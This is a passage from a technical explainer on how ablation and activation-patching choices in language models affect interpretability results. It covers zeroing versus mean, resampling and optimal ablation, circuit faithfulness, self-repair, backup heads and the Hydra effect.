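For the median part, a better constant would avoid nearly nine tenths of the damage from zeroing and two thirds of the damage from mean ablation. If Li and Janson are right that this avoidable damage comes from false information, it makes up most of what both methods measure. Zeroing also changes the order of importance, since its ranking agrees with the counterfactual ranking much less than the other methods' rankings do.

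Li and Janson compare the methods with counterfactual ablation because they regard it as the best earlier measure of deletion, at least where good pairs exist. Optimal ablation comes closest to it, which is encouraging but doesn't show that either ranking is correct. The average counterfactual gap is over eight times the average optimal gap, a larger difference than between the medians. A minority of parts must therefore have far larger gaps under counterfactual ablation, perhaps because the random names make some heads signal a person who isn't in the sentence.

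The choice of replacement value also matters for whole circuits. Li and Janson treated GPT-2 small as a network of 32,491 connections and searched for small sets of connections that preserve its predictions when everything else is ablated. With 1,000 connections, the gap of the best circuit under optimal ablation was 32% lower than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling. They also tested the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. Under the older methods, an algorithm found circuits with fewer connections and gaps 84–85% lower than that circuit's, but under optimal ablation the best circuit of the same size had a gap only 29% lower. Li and Janson take this as evidence that the human researchers had found the important parts and that spoofing had made their circuit look worse than it was.

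In a different task, the replacement value changed where a fact seemed to be processed. Researchers often take a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" and corrupt the words for the subject with random noise. They then restore the original activations of a few layers and measure how much of the lost probability of "Paris" returns. Li and Janson repeated this in GPT-2 XL, a larger model, with a trained constant in place of the noise. At the last word of the prompt, the best window of five attention layers recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant, while the best window with noise recovered 20.2%. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The constant therefore separated important layers from unimportant ones more clearly, perhaps partly because it deleted more information than the noise did. The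 noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 30.6% to 12.3%, and the constant lowered it to 8.7%.

### Twelve neurons with nearly constant activations

Two ablations of the same neurons can give completely different results, as an experiment from November 2026 shows. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, ten questions about capital cities, each with two options such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". He measured the answer margin, which is the logit difference between the correct letter and the other one. He selected 12 neurons from two of the model's layers by the effect of zeroing them. Six had the largest measured effects, and the other six had the next largest effects according to a gradient estimate.

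When Yavuz set all 12 selected neurons to zero at the last token of the prompt, the margin fell by 27%. Zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers barely changed it. The selected neurons also passed other common checks. Their joint effect was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, and it carried over to rephrased questions. On ten new questions, zeroing the same neurons lowered the margin by 24%.

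When Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, the margin hardly moved, whether or not the other question had the same correct letter. Replacing the activations with their average over other questions had no effect either. So the earlier result doesn't show that the neurons help the model to recall capitals, though a researcher could easily conclude that from it.

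Zeroing and resampling disagreed because the neurons' activations were typically large but nearly constant. The median neuron had a magnitude of 2.53 but deviated from its average on the other questions by only 0.12, so in the split above, μ is large and *d*(*x*) is tiny. Resampling moved such a neuron by about as much as it normally varies, while zeroing moved it roughly twenty times as far, to a value well outside its normal range on these questions. The selection procedure probably favoured these neurons because zeroing changes a large constant activation a lot. The transfer to new questions is also less impressive than it looks, because zeroing a neuron that has the same value on every question is the same intervention each time.

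So the output depends on these neurons, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carry information about a particular capital. In that respect they resemble the radio's power supply. They may still respond to something all the prompts share, such as the multiple-choice format. Resampling from other capital questions could not reveal this, because those questions share it too, but activations from unrelated text might have had a large effect. The experiment also tested only one small model on twenty questions.

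Zeroing and resampling sometimes agree. Yavuz also tested two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, and again selected neurons by zeroing. In a slightly larger Qwen model, zeroing these neurons lowered the margin by a median of 131% of its original size, enough to reverse the answer, and inserting their values from a different question lowered it by 137%. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes a case where three methods agree exactly. The model had learned from examples in its prompt to give sums that were one too large. Zeroing a set of attention heads, replacing their outputs with averages from ordinary addition, and replacing them with values specific to each example each made the model return to correct sums every time. If a part's contribution varies strongly with the input and later layers depend on that variation,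 almost any replacement will reveal it.

### How circuit scores depend on the ablation

Researchers usually test a circuit by its faithfulness, meaning how closely the model's behaviour with only the circuit intact matches that of the full model. Miller and colleagues examined this measure on several published circuits. They list six choices a researcher has to make, including the replacement value. Seven earlier studies had each made a different combination of these choices.

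Miller and colleagues took the test behind the 87% score of Wang and colleagues' circuit and changed one choice at a time:

- Resampling in place of mean ablation lowered the score.
- Ablating single connections, so that only one later part receives the new value from a given head, raised it substantially. Ablating a whole head changes what every later part receives.
- Wang and colleagues had specified the token positions at which each head belongs to the circuit. Keeping the circuit's connections intact only at those positions gave a median above 100%, while ignoring positions lowered the scores.

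Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit alone favoured the wrong name. A score above 100% isn't a success either, because the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does. Miller and colleagues are concerned by the high score for single connections at specific positions, because that test best matches Wang and colleagues' claims about their circuit.

Even with the same ablation, the score depended on how the results were averaged. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all sentences before computing the percentage. Computing a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gave much higher scores. A few sentences scored in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model's logit difference on them was close to zero. The circuit reproduced the model's behaviour on average, but not on many individual sentences.

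Miller and colleagues argue that these differences arise because different ablations test different tasks, not just from noise in a crude measurement. Their clearest example is a tiny transformer compiled from a known algorithm rather than trained. At each position in a string of letters, it outputs the proportion of letters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries information about position, which the computation needs and which is the same for every string. Resampling therefore leaves that information intact and makes the connection look unnecessary, while zeroing destroys it and makes the connection look essential.

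Earlier researchers tested three circuit-finding algorithms on this model and treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer, even though the algorithms used resampling. The algorithms appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the resampling circuit as the answer and ran all three algorithms on connections, each recovered it perfectly. The choice of replacement value also matters when studying how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects. Zero ablation is appropriate if the circuit should include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation is appropriate if researchers only want to know how it chooses between names.

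Later comparisons support the claim that scores depend on the replacement, though they do not agree on a best one. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, ran one circuit-finding algorithm with three kinds of ablation. They defined faithfulness as

(*m*(circuit) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(model) − *m*(∅)),

where *m* is the logit difference and ∅ is the model with every part ablated. They then averaged the distance of this ratio from 1 over circuits of many sizes, so that 0 is a perfect score. For indirect objects in GPT-2 small, counterfactual ablation scored 0.03, mean ablation 0.29 and optimal ablation 0.30, while random circuits scored 0.75. In a small Qwen model the three methods were nearly level, at 0.15, 0.18 and 0.16.

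The advantage of counterfactual ablation in GPT-2 small is less informative than it seems, because Mueller and colleagues evaluated every circuit with counterfactual ablation and expected circuits found using it to do best. In a model they built with a known circuit, mean ablation (0.78) and optimal ablation (0.77) identified the correct connections slightly better than counterfactual ablation (0.73), where 1 is a perfect score.

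Several other results count against zeroing. García-Carrasco and colleagues deleted parts of GPT-2 small one by one to obtain a smaller model that could still complete acronyms such as "CEO". Mean ablation let them remove a third of the parameters, and all but two attention heads, without any errors on their test data. With zero ablation, accuracy collapsed once they removed more than about 20%. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses single ablations to rank heads in GPT-2 small and checks whether the ranking picks out known backup heads, which partly take over when other heads are missing. Zeroing scored 0.603, resampling 0.691 and mean ablation 0.753, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports that faithfulness varied more with zero ablation than with mean ablation.

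Mean ablation is now common, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses it in all its circuit evaluations. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that mean ablation gives much more complete circuits than swapping in activations from paired prompts, which doesn't change anything that is the same in both prompts.

### Limits of optimal ablation

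Optimal ablation takes a lot of computation because each part needs its own optimisation, and the best constants change with the set of parts removed. Algorithms that test thousands of candidate circuits one after another therefore cannot use it directly. Mueller and colleagues found it intractable in their larger models. In the smaller ones, they computed the constants separately from the search for the circuit, a simplification that may have reduced the method's accuracy.

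The best constant also depends on the inputs. A constant that Li and Janson train on sentences about giving things to people may preserve everything these sentences share but could do badly on ordinary text. A small gap on a narrow dataset therefore does not show that the part is unimportant elsewhere.

Some spoofing may remain. If every value of a part conveys precise information about the input, no value means "unknown", and even the best constant is misleading on most inputs. Li and Janson acknowledge this, and also that a trained constant may lead the network to do the task through a mechanism it did not use before. They think a network is unlikely to have many dormant mechanisms for a complex task, because such redundancy would waste capacity. This is only partly reassuring, because Amjad and colleagues found that trained networks contain neurons that duplicate each other.

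One could also argue that a good test should not minimise spoofing at all, because if later layers really don't use a part, false information from it cannot affect them. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes a stricter standard, under which a part is irrelevant only if one can replace its value with any value it takes on the training text. In early tests, this standard was much harder for circuits to meet than mean ablation. If a part fails it but has an optimal gap near zero, the model does not need the part's information for this task, but the part still has causal influence because a wrong value would change the output.

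Optimal ablation cannot detect a part that supplies a constant the rest of the network depends on. Yavuz did not compute optimal gaps, but his 12 neurons would almost certainly have very small ones, because replacing them with their average values already preserves the answer margin. Li and Janson would count the 27% drop under zeroing as spoofing, but one could equally say that zeroing removes something necessary that the neurons provide. The difference lies in what "without the part" means. Li and Janson mean without its information about the input, whereas someone who wants to delete the neurons from the model means without any contribution from them.

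Comparing several replacements for the same part helps show which aspect of its output matters. If zeroing does great damage while mean ablation and resampling do almost none, the network relies on the part's constant output rather than on its variation within the dataset. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) measures how the effect of each fixed set of attention heads changes with the replacement, without assuming that one correct circuit exists independently of that choice.

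## Removing a part when other parts compensate

Even with an ideal replacement value, removing one part at a time can miss the parts that matter. Suppose a network copies its input, which is 0 or 1, into two nodes A and B, and outputs A OR B. When the input is 1, setting either node to 0 doesn't change the output, because the other node is still 1. Setting both to 0 changes the output to 0. Each node therefore has an ablation score of 0, although the output depends entirely on A and B.

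### Dividing the credit between parts

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is one way to give A and B a share of the credit. Let *N* be the set of all *n* parts, and let *v*(*S*) be the network's performance when only the parts in *S* are intact. The Shapley value of part *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ],

where the sum runs over all sets *S* that do not contain *i*. This is the same as starting with everything ablated, restoring the parts one at a time in random order, and averaging how much performance rises when part *i* returns. In the OR network, A raises the output from 0 to 1 if it returns first and adds nothing if it returns second, so its Shapley value is ½, and so is B's. The values always add up to the difference between the intact network and the fully ablated one.

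If the output were A AND B instead, removing either node would destroy the behaviour, so each would have an ablation score of 1. Their Shapley values would still be ½. Shapley values therefore divide the credit sensibly in both networks, but they don't show whether the parts can replace each other or need each other. Comparing the joint ablation with the single ones does show this. In the OR network, the joint effect (1) is greater than the sum of the single effects (0), while in the AND network the joint effect (also 1) is less than the sum (2).

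*Conditional Co-Ablation* cites Neuron Shapley, a 2020 method by Ghorbani and Zou that applies this averaging to neurons. Most networks have too many subsets to compute exact values, so researchers have to estimate them from a sample. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, for example, have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets.

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, sample subsets for a slightly different purpose. Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), zeroes the weights of a random set of components *C*′, records the network's output on one example, and repeats this many times. It then fits a linear model,

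output ≈ *b* + the sum of *w*ᵢ over all components *i* outside *C*′,

and uses *w*ᵢ as the score of component *i*. They tested the scores by predicting the output after new random ablations, and compared them with scores from ablating one component at a time. The last two columns below give the average correlation between predicted and actual outputs. Components are convolutional filters in the two ResNets and rows of weight matrices in the vision transformer.

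| Network | Components | Ablated runs | Share removed per run | COAR | Single ablations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | 2,306 | 50,000 | 10% | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 22,720 | 100,000 | 5% | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| Vision transformer (ImageNet) | 82,944 | 200,000 | 5% | 0.76 | 0.65 |

COAR predicts the effect of removing many components better than single ablations do, but it requires tens or hundreds of thousands of runs. Its scores are also useful for editing models. Shah and colleagues zeroed eight filters of the ImageNet ResNet-50, lowering its accuracy on chain-link fences from 66% to 20% while preserving its overall accuracy.

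COAR can still miss a backup, as the OR network shows. If each run removes every part with probability *p*, A's score is *p*, because A makes a difference only in the runs where B is missing. Removing 5% of the parts at a time would give A and B scores of 0.05 each, barely better than single ablation. With *p* = ½ they score ½, but the fitted model then predicts outputs of 1.25, 0.75 and 0.25 for two, one and no intact nodes, instead of the true 1, 1 and 0, because no linear model can represent an OR. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that real networks are not linear in their components either, and defend the model by how well it predicts. They also caution that COAR predicts the effect of zeroing a component, which is not the same as cleanly removing it.

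### Direct and total effects

To detect compensation, researchers separate what a part contributes to the output itself from everything that happens when they change it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define two effects of changing a part from its normal value *z* to another value *z*′:

- The total effect is the change in the output when all later parts run as usual and respond to *z*′. An ordinary ablation measures this.
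- The direct effect is the change in the output when every other part keeps the value it had in the intact run.

In a transformer, we can compute a part's direct effect from a single run. The final residual stream is a sum, so each part adds a definite amount to each logit as long as the rescaling before the final matrix stays fixed. A part near the start of the network may have almost no direct effect but a large total effect, because it affects the logits by supplying information to later parts.

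One would expect ablating a part to cost at least its direct effect, and usually more, since later parts that relied on it should also get worse. When the cost is smaller, something downstream has made up the difference. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure this as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the part's direct effect.

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If the logit had fallen by 0.8, the result would be −0.3, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage because later parts do worse after the ablation.

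### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The circuit for indirect objects contains three name mover heads, which copy the right name into the output. To check for further copies of these heads, Wang and colleagues knocked out all three at once. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They found that other heads in the late layers now had a direct effect on the answer, and labelled the eight strongest "backup name movers". In the intact model, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers. Two more attended equally to both names and copied them, and the other two mostly copied the subject, which is the wrong answer.

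*Conditional Co-Ablation* repeats the experiment and tests whether these heads are responsible for the recovery. In the intact model, the eight heads directly added 0.57 to the logit difference. Removing the three name movers raised this contribution to 1.68, and the total logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. When the eight heads were also frozen at their original outputs, so that they could not respond, the logit difference fell by another 0.57.

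Backups also cause trouble for anyone testing a circuit. Wang and colleagues describe a model in which two identical circuits work side by side and an OR combines their results. Either circuit alone reproduces the model's behaviour, so a test of faithfulness would approve an explanation that leaves out half of the mechanism. They therefore added a test of completeness. If *F* is the average logit difference, *M* the model and *C* the circuit, then

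|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

should be small for every set *K* of heads in the circuit. In the OR model, a circuit with only one of the two halves fails when *K* is that half, because the circuit then has nothing left and the model still works.

The paper's circuit passed the test when *K* was chosen at random or contained one type of head at a time. But a search for the worst case found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. A simpler circuit without the backup heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the circuit that included them was off by 0.46, so judging by faithfulness alone would have favored the less complete explanation.

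No score computed for one component at a time in the intact model can detect a backup that has no effect until another part is removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves this with an example in which a backup and an irrelevant component have the same activation and gradient, both have an ablation effect of zero, and they differ only after another part is removed. The paper instead ablates each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of primary heads, and ranks candidates by how much their effect grows. With the three name movers as the primary set, the ranking identified the eight backups with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Using other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage gave a score of only 0.40, so the method detects backups for these particular heads rather than a general response to damage.

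The method requires knowing the primary set already, and it works less well where no one has labelled the backups in advance. Its ranking agreed with a direct measurement of repair in eleven of the twelve tests, which covered four kinds of mechanism, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, which trains a network to cope with missing parts. But McGrath and colleagues found compensation even in a model trained without dropout, a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts to be completed with a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one whole attention or MLP layer with that layer's output on other prompts, and measured the logit of the token to which the intact model gave the highest probability.

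For most prompts and layers, the direct effect was larger than the total effect, because the ablation changed the outputs of later layers in two ways. In some cases, a later attention layer contributed more after the ablation. For example, when the experimenters ablated attention layer 18, layer 20 made up for part of the lost effect. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical beast that grows new heads to replace severed ones. In other cases, late MLP layers had been lowering the logit of the favoured token, and they lowered it less once the attention layer that promoted it was ablated.

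The two kinds of compensation together restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers, where they were strongest. When layer 23 of 32 was ablated, the size of the direct effect predicted 92% of the variation in the compensation, and nearly all of it came from MLP layers. On average, compensation was incomplete at every layer after the thirteenth, so ablation still showed that those layers mattered, but it made them look much less important than their direct effects did.

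This shows that dropout isn't necessary for the effect, although it may still have contributed in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues find the effect puzzling because a model never loses a layer in normal use. They conjecture that training may occasionally break parts of the network and so favor robustness to such damage.

Either kind of compensation can produce a total effect of zero, as two toy networks in their paper show. Both compute *y* = *x* + *f*, where *x* copies the input *u* and *f* is computed later. In the first, *f* = −*x*, so *f* cancels *x* and the output is always 0. In the second, *f* is 0 while *x* is intact and becomes *u* if *x* is ablated, so the output is always *u*. Ablating *x* changes neither network's output, even though *x* produces the second network's whole output when nothing is ablated.

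### Compensation on ordinary text

Those experiments used narrow tasks, and McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers. Rushing and Nanda instead ablated single attention heads in several families of language models, using text from the models' training data. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text, and for most measurements kept only the 2% of tokens on which the head had the largest direct effect.

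Many heads in later layers showed self-repair in every model family, but the amount varied widely between heads, and between tokens for a single head. On some tokens, later parts made up for almost none of the loss. On others they overcompensated, so the model predicted the right token more confidently without the head. For some heads, the direct effect on a token hardly predicted the effect of ablation.

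Part of the repair came from a step that most interpretability research ignores. Before the final matrix, the model divides the residual stream by a number *S* proportional to its length. Removing a head that points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number *S*′, and all the remaining contributions grow. If no other part responds, the change in the correct token's logit is

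(*S*/*S*′ − 1) × original logit + (*S*/*S*′) × change in direct effect.

Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this as a rough guide because the ratios were so noisy. For one head they examined closely, zeroing its output reduced the norm of the residual stream on every token, while mean ablation did so on 98.75% of tokens and resampling on 90.66%.

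Some of the remaining repair came from individual neurons that partly cancel the output of earlier parts. If a head adds *x* to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7*x* in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3*x*. A few neurons often accounted for much of this repair. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, the most helpful neuron in the last layer offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But different neurons compensated on different texts. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens.

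Rushing and Nanda conclude that self-repair probably has no single explanation. They also offer a more speculative idea, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which the stream holds a draft of the answer and many layers reduce its remaining error. If one head fails to copy a name, the stream still indicates that a name is needed, and a later head supplies it. As evidence, they found that the backup heads copy names on more general text, and that they start copying names in the indirect object task when given the input that the name movers normally receive. However, heads for more basic operations, such as induction heads, did not seem to have replacements, so the hypothesis may apply to only some tasks.

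*Conditional Co-Ablation* held the scale fixed and found that the backup heads kept about 80% of the growth in their effect, so rescaling doesn't account for most of that growth.

### Compensation as a fixed opposition

Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensating parts oppose the removed part all along, and that an ablation merely releases this opposition. The word "backup" instead suggests a part that is idle until another one fails. A single ablation compares only two states of the network, so it cannot distinguish these two possibilities. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength of a signal in steps, using the scale λ from their analysis of ablations. A neuron has its normal value at λ = 1, a neutral value at λ = 0, and the value from a statement with the opposite truth value at λ = −1.

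They studied four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether a statement was true or false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons carried slightly more than half of the signal for the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues set the core to a chosen λ and measured the contribution of each later unit *r*, defined as how far the margin for the correct verdict fell when they also replaced *r*'s activation with its value on the opposite statement. (They computed that value with the core altered in the mirror-image way.) They propose that the contribution follows a straight line,

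*E*ᵣ(λ) = ownᵣ + γᵣλ.

Here ownᵣ is the unit's contribution independent of the core, and γᵣ is how strongly its contribution depends on the core. A unit with a negative γᵣ is a counterweight, which contributes more as the core's signal weakens. A unit with a positive γᵣ is a relay, which passes the signal on. For example, a counterweight with own = 1 and γ = −2 contributes −1 in the intact model, +1 when the core is neutral and +3 when the core's signal is reversed. The same rule produces all three values, but someone who saw only the first and last might think that the unit's role had changed in response to the damage. One neuron's contribution to the correct verdict in the Gemma model changed in this way, from −2.1 to +3.9.

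Of the 81 later units that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, 52 of them counterweights and 16 relays. Ahmad and colleagues tested the straight line by fitting it at λ = 1, 0 and −1 and predicting the contributions at ½ and −½. The median error was 9% of a unit's range, and the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation, depending on the model. A unit that stayed idle until the signal fell below some level would have fitted the line badly. The strength of the dependence also correlated (0.73) with how closely the direction the core writes matches the direction the unit reads. One can compute this match from the weights without running the model. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads the team could test in the indirect object circuit followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

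This is good evidence that compensation on these tasks is gradual and already present in the weights, but weaker evidence for the single explanation of self-repair that Ahmad and colleagues propose. They tested the law mainly on one true-or-false task, at the one position where the model outputs its answer, and only between λ = −1 and 1, beyond which the response levels off. The 81 units were chosen because they promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold elsewhere. The held-out values lie between the fitted ones, where, as Ahmad and colleagues note, other smooth curves would probably predict well too.

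A negative slope also does not establish that a unit works against the core. Suppose the core contributes λ*s* to the margin, and a later unit adds a fraction *k* of the remaining gap to some target *T*. The unit then adds *k*(*T* − λ*s*) = *kT* − *ks*λ, which is a counterweight with own = *kT* and γ = −*ks*. Iterative inference would produce this pattern. The backup heads in GPT-2 small fit it, because they already favoured the right name slightly in the intact model and favoured it more when the name movers were removed.

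The law might explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found. Resampling sets a part to a different λ on each text, so even a unit with a fixed slope would seem to compensate by different amounts. Nobody has tested this on ordinary text.

### Different neurons that change the same answer

Most of these experiments removed parts one at a time or in a few chosen groups. A set of 12 neurons has only 4,096 subsets, and Yavuz tested them all with his two-step questions. To name the killer in *The Lion King* (Scar), for example, one first has to identify the main character (Simba). For each question, he looked for 12 neurons whose values, when copied from the first step ("Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?"), most reduced the model's preference for the final answer ("Scar") over the intermediate one ("Simba"). He counted an answer as flipped when the model came to prefer the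 intermediate one.

Copying all 12 values flipped the answer to 10 of 11 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 in Gemma-3-1B. Copying values from random neurons never flipped an answer. The full group was rarely needed. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that worked had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. Yavuz also found two non-overlapping subsets that could each flip the answer alone for 3 of the 10 questions that the full group flipped in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma.

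Showing that changing certain neurons flips an answer doesn't identify *the* neurons responsible for it, because changing a different subset may flip it too. (Whole circuits can also have alternatives.) Two such subsets are not redundant in the way that A and B are in the OR network. Changing either subset is enough to flip the answer, whereas changing one node in the OR network did nothing. For example, if the model prefers "Scar" by a margin of 1.5 and changing either of two unrelated neurons lowers that margin by 2, either change flips the answer, even though the neurons neither duplicate nor compensate for each other.

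The size of the original margin seems to explain much of the result. Pooling the models, Yavuz found disjoint subsets for 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger one. He chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, so the pattern needs confirmation. The neurons' effects overlapped somewhat, since a subset typically had about 80% of the effect that its members' separate effects would predict. Either compensation by later layers or a response that levels off could produce this shortfall.

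Yavuz chose the 12 neurons mainly for their individual effects, so his search would probably have missed a pair like A and B. He also identified the disjoint subsets using only the margin, without checking the text the model then wrote.

### When ablation understates or overstates importance

An ablation can understate a part's importance even if no other part responds to it. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) gives an example. In its simplest form, a network decides by the sign of the sum of two parts, each of which contributes +1 on one input and −½ on another. On the second input, the sum is −1. Deleting either part changes the sum to −½ but leaves the decision the same, so both parts look dispensable. However, replacing either part's value with its +1 from the first input changes the sum to +½ and reverses the decision, which makes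 each part look decisive. Measuring the sum instead of the decision would have shown that deleting a part halves the sum.

Measuring the sum would not help with the OR network, where the output does not change until both nodes are removed. In general, removing a single part understates its importance when the remaining parts already suffice, when later parts contribute more after the removal, or when the removal also takes away something that was cancelling the part's effect. If every part's measured effect shrank by the same proportion, the ranking would stay the same. Rushing and Nanda think searches for circuits are fairly safe because a few parts usually matter so much more than the rest that they are easy to identify even when other parts partly compensate. Parts near the cut-off could still be wrongly included or excluded.

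Removing a part can also disrupt later parts, which increases the total effect instead of reducing it as compensation does. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the right name's logit, and after its removal a later head attends to the wrong name, which lowers the logit by another 1.0. The total effect is a drop of 1.5, three times the direct effect. If the later head relies on the first head's output to attend to the right name, the extra drop is part of the first head's importance. If the later head failed because the replacement value never occurred in training, the ablation overstates the first head's importance. The total effect is the same in both cases, but comparing replacement values would help to tell them apart. Holding the later head at its normal output would show how much of the drop passes through it. Rushing and Nanda recommend holding the rescaling step fixed and avoiding zero ablation,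 since both keep the network closer to its normal states.

Removing several parts together can reveal redundancy, but it also disturbs the network more, so a large joint effect may only mean that the model no longer works properly. *Conditional Co-Ablation* checks for this by measuring how much the model's predictions change on unrelated text. Removing the name movers and the method's eight top-ranked heads changed those predictions by a KL divergence of 0.14. Removing the name movers and the next eight heads changed them by 0.86, so any harm to the indirect object task from that second removal is weak evidence that those eight heads are backups.

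## Swapping in activations from another input

Ablation can show that a model's answer gets worse without a part. Activation patching tests the more specific prediction that, if a part carries the information that distinguishes two inputs, copying its activation from one run into the other should change the output in the way that information implies. The counterfactual ablation described earlier copies an activation from the counterfactual run into the original run, and researchers can also copy from the original run into the counterfactual one.

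### Patching in both directions

"When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" should continue with "John". Changing the second "Mary" to "John" makes "Mary" the right answer and keeps the number of tokens the same. With the first prompt as the clean one and the second as the corrupted one, an experimenter can test an S-inhibition head as follows:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the head's output at the last token.
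2. Run the model on the clean prompt, but replace the head's output at that position with the saved one. All later parts run as usual and respond to the new value.
3. Compare the logit difference ("John" minus "Mary") with its value in the ordinary clean run.
4. Repeat for other heads, layers and positions.

Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 on the clean prompt and −3.5 on the corrupted one. If patching the head lowers it from 3.5 to 2.1, the patch has moved it a fifth of the way from the clean value to the corrupted one.

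*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls this direction "noising". If noising breaks the behaviour, the original activation was necessary to maintain it. In "denoising", the experimenter copies a clean activation into the corrupted run. If the model then predicts "John" again, the activation was sufficient to restore the behaviour.

Both results depend on the state of the rest of the network, so noising and denoising can disagree. Like single ablations, noising one node at a time finds neither node in the earlier network that outputs A OR B, but finds both if the output is A AND B. Denoising one node at a time finds both nodes in the OR network, because either clean node is enough to restore the output. It finds neither in the AND network, which needs both, so it tends to miss parts that only work together.

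"Sufficient" also has a narrow meaning here, because patching one activation can restore a behaviour even though the model needs several earlier parts to produce that activation. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together by promoting "Prize". If we replace both words with random ones, restoring the neuron's clean activation brings the answer back, because that activation already includes the effect of the head's output. Restoring the head's output alone does not, because "Peace" is still missing.

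Denoising can also give a false positive. In the example above, the corrupted run has a logit difference of −3.5. A patch that merely damages the model, so that it favours neither name, raises this to 0 and seems to restore half of the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the logits of the two answers separately.

### What the second input controls

Patching can only detect parts whose activations differ between the two prompts, so the choice of corrupted prompt determines what the experiment tests. The table adapts some of Heimersheim and Nanda's options to the sentence about Mary and John.

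| Corrupted prompt | Right answer | What differs from the clean prompt |
|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John …, John gave | Mary | The right name and its position |
| When John and Mary …, John gave | Mary | The right name, but not its position |
| When John and Mary …, Mary gave | John | The position of the right name, but not the name |
| When Mary and John …, Alice gave | Unclear | Whether any name occurs twice |

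GPT-2 small partly solves the task by signalling whether to avoid the first or the second name. On the clean prompt, the signal is to avoid the first, "Mary". On the third prompt, which has the names in the other order, it is to avoid the second. If an experimenter copies the signal from the third prompt into the clean run, the model should avoid "John" and answer "Mary", which is wrong for both prompts. An ablation could make the model less sure of "John", but it would give no reason to expect "Mary" specifically.

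None of these prompts would reveal a part that promotes names in general. Khemais proves that when parts simply add to the output, patching one changes the output by the difference between its contributions on the two inputs, while deleting it removes its whole contribution on one input.

Ordinary patching also doesn't show how a part's influence reaches the output. Head A might act only through head B, or it might act directly while B amplifies A's output. Path patching separates these cases by giving the new value to a single later part while the others still receive the old one.

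### Patching along a direction

A layer can represent several properties at once, and replacing its whole activation replaces all of them. Researchers can instead patch a single direction. If *a* is the activation in the current run, *a*′ is the activation on the other input, and *v* is a vector of length 1, the patched activation is

*a* + (*v*·*a*′ − *v*·*a*) *v*.

This replaces the activation's value along *v* with the other input's value and leaves everything perpendicular to *v* unchanged. Patching a subspace does the same for several mutually perpendicular directions.

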